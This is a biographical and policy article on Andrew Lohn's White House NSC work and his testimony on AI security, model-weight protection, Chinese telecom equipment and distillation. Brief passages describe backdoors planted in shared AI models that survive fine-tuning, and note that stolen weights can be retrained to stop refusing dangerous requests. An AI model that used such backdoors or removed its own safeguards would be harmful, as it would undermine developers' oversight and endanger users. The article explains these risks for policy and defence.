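# Andrew Lohn at the White House National Security Council, 2023–2024

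## The post and how Lohn came to it

Andrew Lohn is a researcher in artificial intelligence (AI) and cybersecurity at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organization in Washington. In 2023 and 2024 he worked at the White House as a Director for Emerging Technology on the National Security Council (NSC) staff. The president uses the NSC to coordinate foreign, military and domestic security policy. Public information about Lohn's own part in that work comes mainly from official biographies and two recollections he gave at a hearing in April 2026.

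### The council and its staff

Congress created the NSC in 1947 to integrate domestic, foreign and military policy and to make the armed services and the departments cooperate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Security Council*. The council itself consists of the president, the vice president and the secretaries of state, defense, energy and the treasury, and other officials attend at the president's request. Each president decides how the system around the council operates, and Joe Biden did so in a memorandum of 4 February 2021, as the Congressional Research Service noted that June.

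In Washington, "the NSC" usually means the staff, which the national security advisor heads and which works through committees with members from the departments. According to the Belfer Center's *Explainer US National Security Council NSC*, the committees exist so that officials can settle disagreements at a low level before they reach the president, and so that every department with something at stake gets a hearing. The staff is small for what it covers. Congress capped the number of policy staff at 200 in the defense act for fiscal year 2017, according to Senator Ron Johnson's *Background on the National Security Council and the President's recent moves* (2017). Some are political appointees, and many others are on loan.

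A director is a working-level official who covers a particular subject and reports to a senior director. Thomas Krueger, a director for strategic trade and nonproliferation from 2020 to 2022, was responsible for advising the president and the national security advisor on export controls and coordinating the agencies' positions on them, according to Just Security's *Thomas Krueger*. Steven Kelly, a senior director, chaired several standing committees. IIoT Day's *Steven Kelly* lists among them the cyber response group and the vulnerabilities equities process, in which agencies decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for their own use.

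A director can call the departments to a meeting, draft the paper they argue over, and advise the people above, but cannot issue a regulation or spend a department's money. The Commerce Department, for instance, issues the rules on export controls, no matter how much of the drafting and arguing happened at the White House. Any one director's work is hard to trace from outside because someone else usually signs the final document.

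### Title, dates and team

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, published a biography of Lohn for its 2026 hearing that lists him as "a Director for Emerging Technology" in 2023 and 2024. CSET's biography calls him "the Director" and gives no dates. "The" would mean that Lohn alone held the title, but no public source establishes whether he did, so "a" is the safer reading.

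The months of his arrival and departure are not public either. "2023 and 2024" could mean the full 24 months or a stay that began late in 2023 and ended early in 2024. This limits what anyone can infer from the dates alone about Lohn's part in a particular decision.

Two White House teams dealt with technology and security in those years. Anne Neuberger, a former director of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, was deputy national security advisor for cyber and emerging technology, the title the Council on Foreign Relations used when introducing her at a panel on future wars. Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology and national security, had earlier been a senior fellow at CSET, according to Sunnylands' *Mr. Tarun Chhabra*.

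No public source places Lohn in either team. His title suggests Neuberger's, because her title and Kelly's both included "emerging technology", whereas Ben Buchanan, another CSET senior fellow who became an NSC director, was "director for technology and national security", the same wording as in Chhabra's title. But White House job titles are not a reliable guide to who worked for whom.

Buchanan later became the White House special advisor for AI, and he held that post when he spoke at the event transcribed in the think tank CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, had also moved to the White House early in the Biden administration. According to The Wire China's *Jason Matheny on Tech, National Security and China* (2024), he was simultaneously deputy assistant to the president for national security, NSC coordinator for technology, and deputy director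 of the White House science office. The move from CSET to the NSC staff was therefore well established by the time Lohn arrived.

### A loan from Georgetown

Lohn took the post under what CSET calls an "Interdepartmental Personnel Act agreement". The law's correct name is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, and it lets federal agencies borrow people from universities, state and local governments, and certain other bodies. GAO, the audit office of Congress, describes such loans as a way for agencies to fill critical skills gaps.

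The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, sets out the terms in its *Intergovernment Personnel Act*. The borrowed person must already have worked for the home institution for at least 90 days in a career position. The agency, the institution and the employee then make a written agreement, which takes one of two forms. Under a detail, the person stays an employee of the home institution for most purposes, keeps its leave system, and cannot join the federal health plan. Under a temporary appointment, the person becomes a federal employee for the duration. In both cases, the assignment ends at once if the person stops being an employee of the home institution. The agreement should also guarantee a return to the old job or to one of comparable pay, duties and seniority.

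The two sides negotiate who pays. The agency may cover all, some or none of the cost, and OPM's guidance is that the side that benefits more should pay the larger share. An assignment may last up to two years, and the regulation in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, allows up to two more if the parties agree. Even on the longest possible reading of its dates, Lohn's service would have fit within the first two years. CSET's biography does not specify whether he was on detail or held an appointment, or how Georgetown and the White House split his salary.

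Federal ethics law applies to borrowed staff as it does to permanent staff. They may not take part in a matter in which they, their immediate family or an organization they are connected with has a financial interest. For a Georgetown employee, that would include a decision on money for Georgetown. They may not act as anyone's agent before the government or disclose confidential information. They may lead a project, assign work and set deadlines, but may not write a federal employee's performance rating or discipline anyone. OPM also tells agencies not to offer borrowed staff permanent jobs.

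Lohn had recommended this kind of exchange to Congress before he took part in one. At a House Science Committee hearing in May 2022, published as *Securing the Digital Commons* (2023), Representative Jim Baird asked how government could best work with industry on software security. Lohn replied that reports of AI researchers' unwillingness to work with government were several years old and "drastically overstated". He wanted more people to work in government for a short time, perhaps at the Defense Department, and then return to their jobs. He thought such exchanges "might be even more valuable than some of the financial opportunities".

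### From nanotechnology to AI security

Lohn trained and worked as an engineer before moving into AI and policy. He earned a bachelor's degree in engineering at McMaster University in Canada and a doctorate in electrical engineering at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and worked on materials and nanotechnology at Sandia National Laboratories, NASA, Hewlett Packard Labs and a few startups. In his speaker profile in Eventible's *Top Rated Speakers*, he mentions "past lives" in nanotechnology, computer device physics and drone delivery, and says he now tries to "nudge policy in AI and cybersecurity".

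Lohn changed fields at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the government. He was an information scientist there and led research mainly on cybersecurity and AI. He then moved to CSET, where he became a senior fellow in its CyberAI Project.

His CSET work before 2023 covered several problems he would soon explain to Congress. He wrote a primer on the weaknesses of machine learning systems. He studied an attack that exploits image resizing, in which a picture looks like one thing to a person but becomes something else at the size the machine uses. He also worked on the shared datasets and models that developers use to build AI systems, and on the growth in computing power behind record-breaking models. That computing power had doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, and he thought it could not keep growing at that pace.

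### Three appearances before Congress

Lohn testified three times in the spring of 2022, to the Senate Armed Services cybersecurity subcommittee on 3 May, to two House Science subcommittees on 11 May and to a House Homeland Security subcommittee on 22 June. He opened *Andrew Lohn's Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Subcommittee on Cybersecurity* by cautioning that he was speaking from outside, since CSET used no classified sources and he had no access to companies' private data, and that there were surely capabilities and incidents he did not know about.

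By Lohn's account, attackers had made little use of AI, probably because ordinary scripts already automated most of the work and a person only had to manage them. He thought that could change if an attacker had too many victims to handle by hand, had targets that were hard to reach over the internet, or needed to act at machine speed. When Russian hackers cut power in Ukraine in 2015, they had to take over the mouse and switch off parts of the grid manually. A year later they had malware that could automate some of those decisions.

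Lohn's other example was the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had fully automated systems defend themselves while breaking into one another. The winner played against top human teams the next day and finished last, though it was ahead of some of them at times. The United States had not repeated the contest, while China had since held at least seven of its own.

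Lohn made most of his requests to the senators in answer to questions, which are recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Artificial Intelligence Applications to Operations in Cyberspace* (2022). When Senator Mark Kelly asked what "appropriate funding" would mean, Lohn was unsure but suggested that tens of millions of dollars would keep the Cyber Grand Challenge going. He considered it a harder problem to get people to install patches, since companies hesitate to apply a fix that may break their systems or force them offline. If AI helps find flaws faster but fixes are still installed slowly, the world could end up "flooded with vulnerabilities" that have known but uninstalled fixes. Attack code, by contrast, already spreads fast because one person writes it and others download it into their toolkits. Lohn concluded that the biggest gains were on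 the defensive side.

Two other answers bear on his later job. When Senator Joe Manchin asked about the attack on the Colonial Pipeline, Lohn said that some old systems would always be hard to patch, so "we might need to have higher standards" for how companies protect themselves. He also thought the Defense Department could get ahead of industry in defending AI against sabotage, because military AI products have natural adversaries that many commercial ones lack.

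Eight days later the subject was open-source software, code that anyone may use and modify. Lohn (2022), in *Securing the Digital Commons*, described an AI supply chain that depends on sharing. Most developers download an existing model, which may have cost anything from thousands to millions of dollars to train, and adapt it with a little data of their own. An attacker who has tampered with the original can leave a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the system misbehave. Such backdoors can survive the adaptation, and Lohn told the members there was no good way to tell whether a downloaded model had one.

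From this he drew a fairly concrete list of requests:

- trusted versions of common AI resources, perhaps through the standards agency NIST or the National AI Research Resource, a planned public pool of computing and data
- money for the cleanup and auditing of shared code, which attract few volunteers
- a prioritized list of the government's AI systems and the resources used to build them
- incentives for agencies to collect a software bill of materials, an inventory of the components in what they buy or build
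- AI experts on the government's red and blue teams, the specialists who attack and defend its own systems as practice

In the discussion, Lohn said that even a label would be an improvement. A resource with a known maker and a clear chain of custody might get an A, while one made by a crowd of people nobody can speak to might get a C. Representative Sean Casten asked whether the community would develop such rules on its own. Lohn doubted it, because people don't properly weigh the damage of a breach until it has happened, and he favored "a little bit of push from the government side".

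Lohn had warned that if China offered the best models, American developers would have to choose between capability and security. His main remedy was for the United States to have competitive models of its own. Representative Jay Obernolte challenged this weaker point, objecting that nobody can build a better version of every capable model a rival releases. Lohn then narrowed the proposal, saying the government should decide which applications matter most and make sure the talent and incentives exist to stay near the front in those. He supported NIST's research on detecting backdoors but did not want to rely on it. The narrower proposal is more practical, though developers outside the priority areas would still have to choose between capability and security.

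The June testimony was about persuasion. In *Securing the Future*, Lohn (2022) reported a CSET experiment in which an AI system wrote tweet-length messages for and against two policies, and volunteers read five each. Those who read arguments for leaving Afghanistan were 50 percent more likely to want the troops out than those who read arguments for staying. Just over half of a control group that read no messages favored sanctions against China. Among people who read five messages against sanctions, almost half were opposed, twice the share in the control group. The sanctions result is more informative because the Afghanistan result compares two groups that had both read propaganda. Lohn acknowledged that nobody knew how long the effect would last.

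He asked Congress to support wider access to AI tools, again perhaps through the National AI Research Resource, and to monitor which countries were acquiring them and why. He also asked for support for media literacy and trustworthy sources, but warned against teaching people to distrust all information. He noted that text generators comparable to the closely guarded one in the experiment were by then free to download.

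At the three hearings, Lohn worried mostly about what foreign states might secretly insert into American systems or show to American readers. He said almost nothing about a foreign state stealing an American company's model, which is the danger the later effort to set cyber standards for AI developers was meant to address.

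## The policy work of 2023 and 2024

Lohn twice recalled his White House work while answering questions at the hearing of 30 April 2026, transcribed in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Taking a Bigger Byte* (2026). He spoke about an attempt to make companies with highly capable AI systems meet cybersecurity standards, and about a campaign to persuade other countries to remove Chinese telecommunications equipment.

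He said "we" both times, which could mean his own team, the NSC staff or the whole administration. No source found so far shows that Lohn helped draft any particular document. The orders, proposals and agreements of those years are therefore evidence of what the administration did, but only background to Lohn's own work.

### Why model weights need guarding

Commissioner Reva Price asked Lohn whether the country was relying on AI companies to police themselves. He said it had been and should move away from that. He added that at the White House "we tried a little bit to push in a couple of different directions" to get such companies to meet cyber standards, "but it was maybe a little bit early". He did not say what those directions were.

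Model weights are the most valuable thing such a company has to guard. A trained model is a very large file of numbers that takes a great deal of money and computing power to produce but very little of either to copy. Nobody can call back a copied file, so the loss from a theft is permanent. A thief can run the model on private machines, where the developer cannot monitor it, cut off access or install a fix. The thief can also train the model a little further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests.

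Lohn told the commission that American AI developers were often "relative upstarts" with little experience as targets of sophisticated espionage. Cyber standards could make it harder for outsiders or employees to steal the model file. They would be less effective against distillation, in which a rival uses the public service much as a customer would and trains its own model on the answers.

### The voluntary commitments of July 2023

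On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had agreed to a list of safeguards. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* gives the full list, and the third of its eight items deals with model weights. The companies promised to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, limit access to people whose jobs required it, set up a program to detect insider threats, and store and use the weights in a suitably secure environment.

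These are sensible measures, but the promise covered only models more powerful than any then released, and the text named GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of released models. It therefore didn't cover the weights of GPT-4, which OpenAI had never published and which were surely worth stealing. Eight more companies signed a second version that September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). Its clause on weights is the same, but its scope depends on each company's own best model instead of the industry's, so even a company well behind the leaders would have had to protect its next big model.

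The companies made the commitments voluntarily, at the government's request. They accepted some outside oversight, but the commitments did not specify who would do the auditing or hold the companies accountable, according to an Associated Press report in PBS News' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023). In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), published by the think tank CNAS, its own Paul Scharre called the commitments a valuable first step that "must lead towards future binding regulations".

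The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The change of president in January 2025 did not end the commitments, since there was no order to rescind. But the government had no means of enforcing them before or after that date.

### Executive Order 14110

Biden's *Executive Order 14110*, issued on 30 October 2023, had legal force. It directed the Commerce Department to require regular reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The company had to report how it protected the training process against sophisticated threats, who owned and held the model's weights, what physical and cyber measures protected the weights, and the results of its red-team tests.

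The order set no minimum level of protection for the weights. A company that kept them on a poorly secured server would have complied as long as it reported doing so.

Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report if the machines were in one data center, had links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size would need a million seconds, or about twelve days, to reach 10^26 operations at its theoretical maximum speed. Real clusters run well below that speed, so several weeks is more realistic.

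Two other passages dealt with security standards more directly. One required NIST to write voluntary guidance for developers of generative AI and dual-use models, as a companion to its secure software framework. The other required the national security advisor and the White House budget director to coordinate steps to mandate AI safety and security guidelines for critical infrastructure.

That second passage might have been one of Lohn's "directions", since the NSC staff works for the national security advisor, but it is not a close fit. It covered the owners and operators of power grids, pipelines and similar infrastructure, whereas Lohn was talking about the companies with the most capable AI. It was also slow, giving the agencies 180 days to write the guidelines and the White House another 240 to take steps toward mandating them. That schedule would have run to late December 2024, four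 weeks before Biden left office.

Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which ended the reporting duty. Trump issued his own order on the subject in June 2026, and it also relies on cooperation. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) provides for a voluntary framework in which developers can ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model" and give the government access to it. The Congressional Research Service describes this as expanding voluntary oversight without introducing licensing.

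### The proposed reporting rule of September 2024

The Commerce Department first collected the information through a mandatory survey, sent on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. In September, its Federal Register notice *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed making the reports routine. Every quarter, a company would notify the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) of any model or cluster above the order's thresholds that it was developing or planned to develop within six months. BIS would reply with detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that no longer met the thresholds would have to file seven quarterly reports of "no change" before it could stop.

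BIS gave mostly military reasons for asking about cybersecurity. It wanted to know which models were secure enough to go into products essential to national defense, and whether the government needed to act to stop foreign adversaries from stealing or misusing the models.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), described the reported information as vital for ensuring that AI systems met "stringent standards" and could withstand cyberattacks. But the proposal contained no security standards, and reporting does not itself make systems more secure. Alan Estevez, the official in charge of BIS, described the rule more accurately when he said it would help the government "understand the capabilities and security" of the most advanced systems.

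BIS probably stopped at reports for a legal reason. It was relying on the Defense Production Act, a law meant to keep American industry ready to supply the military, and it cited a provision for gathering information, which lets the president demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony. Telling a company how to guard its weights would have gone much further, and BIS did not claim that the provision allowed it.

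The reports would also have created a new target, because a government file on how each leading developer protects its weights would be very useful to anyone planning to steal them. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public for advice on how to collect and store it.

The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI laws and policies. Two months later, Trump rescinded the order the rule was meant to carry out.

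### The memorandum of October 2024 and the chip export rule

The National Security Memorandum on AI was one of the products the 2023 order had called for. Buchanan, who worked on it, described it at the CSIS event in December 2024. He said it started from the fact that AI was the first revolutionary technology of its kind that the Defense Department had not paid for. The government had understood nuclear weapons, satellites and the early internet because it funded them, he said, but it had "very little control" over what AI companies put out. Much of the memorandum dealt with bringing the companies' general-purpose systems into military and intelligence work.

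A presidential memorandum of this kind instructs departments and does not bind companies directly. Buchanan said the AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST, was offering to test companies' models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed. "There's no binding anything" from the institute, he said. The tests mainly measure what a model can do, so a model could pass them all even if its weights were stored on an insecure network.

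When Buchanan was interviewed in late 2025 for ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he did not know the memorandum's current status. He said it had given the intelligence agencies a lot of direction, "and then we were all out by January".

The administration came closest to binding security standards in an export rule of January 2025, after the years the commission gives for Lohn's service. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that the rule capped how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy, and that one way to raise the cap was for the provider to meet robust security standards and agree to strict reporting. The rule also placed the first export restrictions on model weights, again using a compute threshold. It tied security to access to chips, which companies badly wanted, but it applied mostly to data centers abroad and did not cover American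 developers' own networks. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

### The argument over binding rules

Buchanan defended the light touch on principle. He told the CSIS audience that "you can go faster when you go safer", citing railroads, where companies and the government worked out safety standards together and trains then ran faster with fewer accidents. He also said that industry constantly asked for one standard instead of 50 state standards or 193 national ones. These are good arguments for having standards, but they do not settle whether the standards should be voluntary. A railroad that ignores a safety standard risks crashing its own trains, whereas a company that loses its model weights may keep its customers while other people suffer the harm, so it has less reason to spend enough on security.

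Some critics thought even the reporting rule took the wrong approach. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to the use of computing thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The general problem with such thresholds is that computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with less computing, so a fixed line at 10^26 misses more and more of the models that matter. The order partly addressed this by telling the Commerce Department to update the conditions regularly. The objection would be stronger against a binding security rule than against a reporting rule, because a badly drawn line would force costly security on some harmless models and exempt some dangerous ones.

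The government might also have struggled to enforce a rule if it had one. In the ChinaTalk interview, Buchanan called doubts about enforcement the best counterargument to the administration's chip export controls, though he never heard opponents make it. He said BIS was "chronically underfunded" and that he could imagine someone concluding the government was not up to the job. He disagreed with that conclusion, and said the administration hired probably more than a thousand people in 2023 and 2024 to build its capacity on AI. Still, checking a company's defenses against foreign spies takes scarce expertise, and the agencies would have had to compete with the AI companies for people who had it.

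The chip controls are also an example of how long a binding rule can take. Buchanan and a few colleagues arrived in 2021 already convinced that computing power was the key to AI. Jake Sullivan, the national security advisor, "gave us a lot of rope", Buchanan recalled. In September 2022, Sullivan gave a speech about keeping as large a lead as possible in certain technologies. Even so, the controls didn't come out until October 2022, after a long process among the departments and against the wishes of Nvidia, the main chip designer. At one meeting somebody told Buchanan that he had worked out the theory "but what we're doing here is practice". He thought some of the delay was justified, because cutting China off from an important technology shouldn't be done lightly.

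Cyber standards for AI developers would have had to go through a similar process. Export control had a big advantage over them because it was an established power with an agency to run it. Anyone who began pushing for the standards in 2023 had at most two years.

Lohn's remark about being "a little bit early" seems to have been about evidence. He told the commission that the case was stronger in 2026 because models were finding flaws in real software and had clear military and economic uses. Officials in 2023 had much less evidence. That year Buchanan pushed for the AI Cyber Challenge, a successor to DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, to find out what machine learning had changed. DARPA ran it in 2024 and 2025. Lohn had wanted such contests to continue, but no source credits him with the revival.

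There was a fairly strong reason to set security standards early. Good security takes years to build, so a company that starts only when its models have become dangerous will have weak defenses for some time. Waiting may still have done less harm than the permanence of a theft suggests, because models age fast and a copy stolen in 2024 would have been worth little to a rival by 2026. But the reporting rule would have been an easy way to begin, and officials would at least have learned how bad the defenses were.

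### Chinese telecommunications equipment

Lohn made his other recollection in passing, while answering a question about AI. Michael Kuiken, the commission's vice chair, had asked the witnesses how well China was doing with open models, whose weights anyone can download. Lohn said China's models were top of the line, and was reminded of his time at the White House, "trying to convince the world to tear out Chinese telecommunications infrastructure".

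The American case against this equipment starts with the manufacturer's access to it. The manufacturer supplies the software updates and often the maintenance, which gives it a way into the phone network for as long as the equipment lasts, and that network carries nearly everything people say and send. Lohn told the commission that China siphons off data as it passes through Chinese telecommunications infrastructure around the world. Joseph Lin, who runs the cyber company Twenty, added that even call records can reveal who associates with whom.

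The case also rests on Chinese law. Commissioner Jonathan Stivers named three laws, on data security, cybersecurity and national intelligence, that compel companies to hand over data when the state asks. A manufacturer with no wish to spy might therefore still have to hand over its data.

The case has gaps. Nigel Cory, a trade consultant on the same panel, agreed that nothing restrained Beijing's access but said there was still no comprehensive assessment of how it worked in practice, only "anecdotal datapoints". Removing the equipment also does not keep Chinese intelligence out, because hackers can break into a network no matter who built it. Lin cited the hacking campaign called Salt Typhoon as evidence that China was targeting the telecommunications providers Americans would depend on in a crisis. A government deciding whether to replace its network had to weigh the certain, immediate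 cost against a plausible danger that was hard to measure.

Washington also had no large American manufacturer to offer in place of Huawei and ZTE, the main Chinese suppliers. The usual alternatives were Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland and Samsung of South Korea. Another was Open RAN, a set of published standards that lets an operator combine equipment from several makers instead of buying a whole network from one. Cory explained that such offers often lose because Chinese firms offer a very low initial price and visible promises of training, while the later drawbacks, such as dependence on one supplier and the risk of state access, are much harder for a procurement official to quantify.

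Lohn recalled the campaign as a contest between offers: "we could offer this model, they could offer that model". By "model" he probably meant a package of technology, not an AI system. He drew a parallel with China's prominence in open AI models, which he said gives it influence around the world and so helps it spread infrastructure from which it can collect data. Buchanan makes a related point in the ChinaTalk interview, where he treats winning the global market, including developing countries, as a separate contest from building the best model.

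Lohn said the danger was "not the models directly". Some large American companies, he said, use Chinese open models to protect their data, because they can run them on their own machines and send nothing to OpenAI or Alphabet. The parallel with phone networks is weakest here, because a phone network ties its operator to the manufacturer, while anyone can run a downloaded model on American or European computers and replace it fairly easily. The parallel holds much better for a country that gets the model bundled with Chinese cloud services and data centers.

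## What Lohn has said about government and research since 2024

### Back at CSET

After the White House, Lohn returned to CSET. He was also a visiting scientist at MIT's FutureTech group, where he studied the economic and technical requirements of AI, according to the biography published by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2026). The two posts overlapped, since CNAS's page for the 10 November 2025 panel *Emerging AI Capabilities and the Future of Cybersecurity* lists him under both. By April 2026 the MIT post had apparently ended and he was leading CSET's CyberAI Project. Buchanan once held that job, according to CSET's *Cyberlaw Podcast Whaling at Scale*.

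Lohn does not seem to have publicly described what it was like to move between research and policymaking, as Buchanan did in the ChinaTalk interview. The closest he has come is the line in his speaker profile about trying to "nudge policy" and a remark at the April 2026 hearing. He said there that devising technical defenses was not Congress's job, but that judging whether they were good enough to justify public investment might be. One of his team members told Claroty's Nexus podcast that CSET's main audience is policymakers in the executive and legislative branches.

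In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), published the month after the hearing, Lohn objects to the habit of asking experts only for the probability of an AI catastrophe. In one study, a group of skeptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.001 and a more worried group put it at 0.25. Lohn wants officials to also ask how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

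He explains the difference with a six-sided die. You have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. You know that at least one of the six faces has a star, and as many as four might, because the three hidden faces could all have one. If someone asks for a probability, you might say one in three, based on the faces you have seen. But that single number doesn't show your ignorance, which is the gap between one-sixth and four-sixths.

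By this method, the two groups in the study might agree on the evidence for catastrophe. Suppose both rate it at 0.0005. The skeptics rate the evidence against at 0.4995 and treat the remaining 0.5 as unknown, while the worried group rates the evidence against at 0.0015 and treats the remaining 0.998 as unknown. Dividing the evidence for catastrophe by the total evidence for and against it gives 0.001 for the skeptics and 0.25 for the worried group. The two groups would then disagree about how strong the evidence against catastrophe is and how much is unknown.

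The extra questions take almost no effort to ask. But the answers are still guesses, as Lohn admits, and different ways of combining experts' answers can give quite different results. When the experts know almost nothing, almost any disaster comes out as highly plausible, which doesn't help an official decide which one to prepare for.

### The papers on attack and defense

In April 2025 Lohn published two papers on how AI might change hacking. CSET (2026) named this line of research as part of the basis for his testimony a year later.

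The broader paper, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favors attackers, nine that it favors defenders, and 48 claims by other scholars about what such conflict is like. Lohn considered how AI might affect each and found no single answer to which side would gain. He called the assessments preliminary. In his view, the goal is to find technology and policy that push the balance toward defense, whichever side is ahead now.

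*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) is narrower and mathematical. It models defense in depth, the practice of placing several imperfect defenses one behind another. If each of n defenses fails with probability p, one attack gets through all of them with probability p^n. The chance that at least one of N independent attacks succeeds is then

L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

For small values this is roughly N times p^n. With ten defenses that each fail 43 percent of the time, five attacks have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a breach. With twenty such defenses, reaching the same risk would take more than 20,000 attacks. A modest number of extra defenses can therefore offset a very large increase in attacks.

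That calculation assumes attackers learn nothing from their failures. Lohn also modeled attackers who can beat a defense every time once they have beaten it. Each defense then falls eventually, so the defender has to notice the attacker and repair the damage first. In his example, 100,000 attackers face 15 defenses that take about 20 attempts each to break, and the defender notices 5 percent of attempts. The chance of any breach is below 5 percent. If the defender noticed only 1 percent of attempts, each attacker would have about a 6 percent chance under the same formula, and a breach by at least one of the 100,000 would be practically certain.

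Lohn's later statements were more pessimistic than this paper. CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarizes an op-ed in which he warned of "the breakdown of core defenses like defense in depth". His written testimony, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026), cites the paper for the claim that defense in depth breaks down against an AI that keeps probing and learning. But the paper concludes that layered defenses have some chance of holding. Both conclusions can be right if detection is poor, which is plausible for many real networks, but the paper does not measure detection in them.

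Either way, the model supports spending on detecting attacks and recovering from them. Lohn made that case at the November 2025 panel, urging the departments of Homeland Security and Energy to pay more attention to resilience (Beard, 2025, *Former NSC official focuses on increasing cyber resilience at agencies*).

### What he asked for in April 2026

Lohn told the commission that China's motives for stealing American AI were mixed. Beijing blocks American AI services, and he said it had bought none of the AI chips that Washington had recently cleared for sale to China. Yet Chinese companies were smuggling in billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips. He attributed this partly to the two countries' different goals. American companies wanted the most capable systems at any cost, while Chinese developers wanted the widest reach and gave away models good enough for most uses.

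But the motives for theft were growing. Anthropic had withheld its new model Mythos, which is unusually good at hacking, from general release, so China could not simply try it. Developers whose models find software flaws also hold long lists of unfixed flaws, and a spy would want those lists as much as the model.

Most of Lohn's requests were about giving existing agencies the means to do their jobs. CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, had lost staff to layoffs and been through repeated shutdowns. He wanted Congress to stabilize and staff it, along with the National Security Agency centers that exchange threat information with companies. He also wanted more money for BIS to police chip exports, and he wanted the law to require location monitoring of restricted chips. He conceded that smugglers could get around it, but thought the chips were so valuable that catching even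 a small fraction of shipments would make the monitoring worthwhile. He also asked for visa policies that would attract and keep foreign researchers.

Lohn's last and broadest request was that Congress demand assurances that AI developers could protect the technology before the country gave them the energy, water, financial backing and regulatory relief they were asking for. Otherwise, he said, Americans would bear the costs and China would share the benefits.

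In 2022 Lohn asked mainly for shared resources and wider access to AI tools, and he worried about sabotage. By 2026 he worried mostly about theft, and he had gone from asking the government to help AI developers to asking it to set conditions on that help. He was concerned about slow patching in both years. In 2026 he reported that some software maintainers had stopped paying for bug reports because they could not handle the volume, and he suggested that whoever uses AI to find a flaw should also do more of the work of writing and testing the fix.

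Lohn was less sure how the government should respond to China directly. Joseph Lin, who testified beside him, wanted continuous American cyber operations against Chinese hackers and the firms that help them. Lohn doubted that cyber operations alone would stop them. He thought China was refraining from cutting off power in the United States because the United States might respond with missiles. He admitted that he tended to see problems such as chip smuggling and data theft as separate, which left the country open to "death by a thousand paper cuts". He said the government should perhaps decide what total amount of theft would cross a line and tell Beijing, but it would have to be ready to act on the threat, and he wasn't sure how strongly it would want to.

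### The distillation estimate

One piece of advice at the hearing came from work done the day before. Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic had accused Chinese developers of distillation, and Lohn's colleague Kyle Miller was leading CSET's study of it. Miller had reviewed the academic literature and found no clear answer on how much distillation helps a rival. CSET's *The AI arms race’s sneakiest tactic* (2026) shows that Miller also appeared that day in a Politico newsletter on whether the practice was a major security threat or a manageable technical problem.

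Lohn noticed that the companies were asking for investment to build larger models without explaining how they would defend them. So he and Miller made a rough calculation, which he described in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission transcript. They asked what share of a model's users would be distilling it, what share a rival would need, and how different the rival's questions would look from other users'. Lohn concluded that detecting distillation was "less impossible than I anticipated, but very challenging".

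He gave the commission no figures, but a hypothetical example shows why the share of users who are distilling matters so much. Suppose 100 of a million accounts are distilling, and a detector catches 99 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary accounts. It would flag 99 distillers and about 10,000 innocent customers. Banning them all would badly hurt the company's business.

Real detectors also have to handle questions that look innocent. Distillers often target a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, notes that each common extraction method also has harmless uses. Distillers also spread out their requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes networks of fraudulent accounts run by services that resell access to its models. When Anthropic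 released a new model during a campaign by the Chinese developer MiniMax, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Stricter checks on customers would help, but Toner (2026), the head of CSET, told a Senate committee the week before that companies have to trade off preventing misuse against easy access to their products. Three federal agencies later recommended combining account, payment and network data to find activity spread across many accounts, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. That is probably better than judging questions one at a time, since a hundred accounts with the same payment source are suspicious even if each asks ordinary questions.

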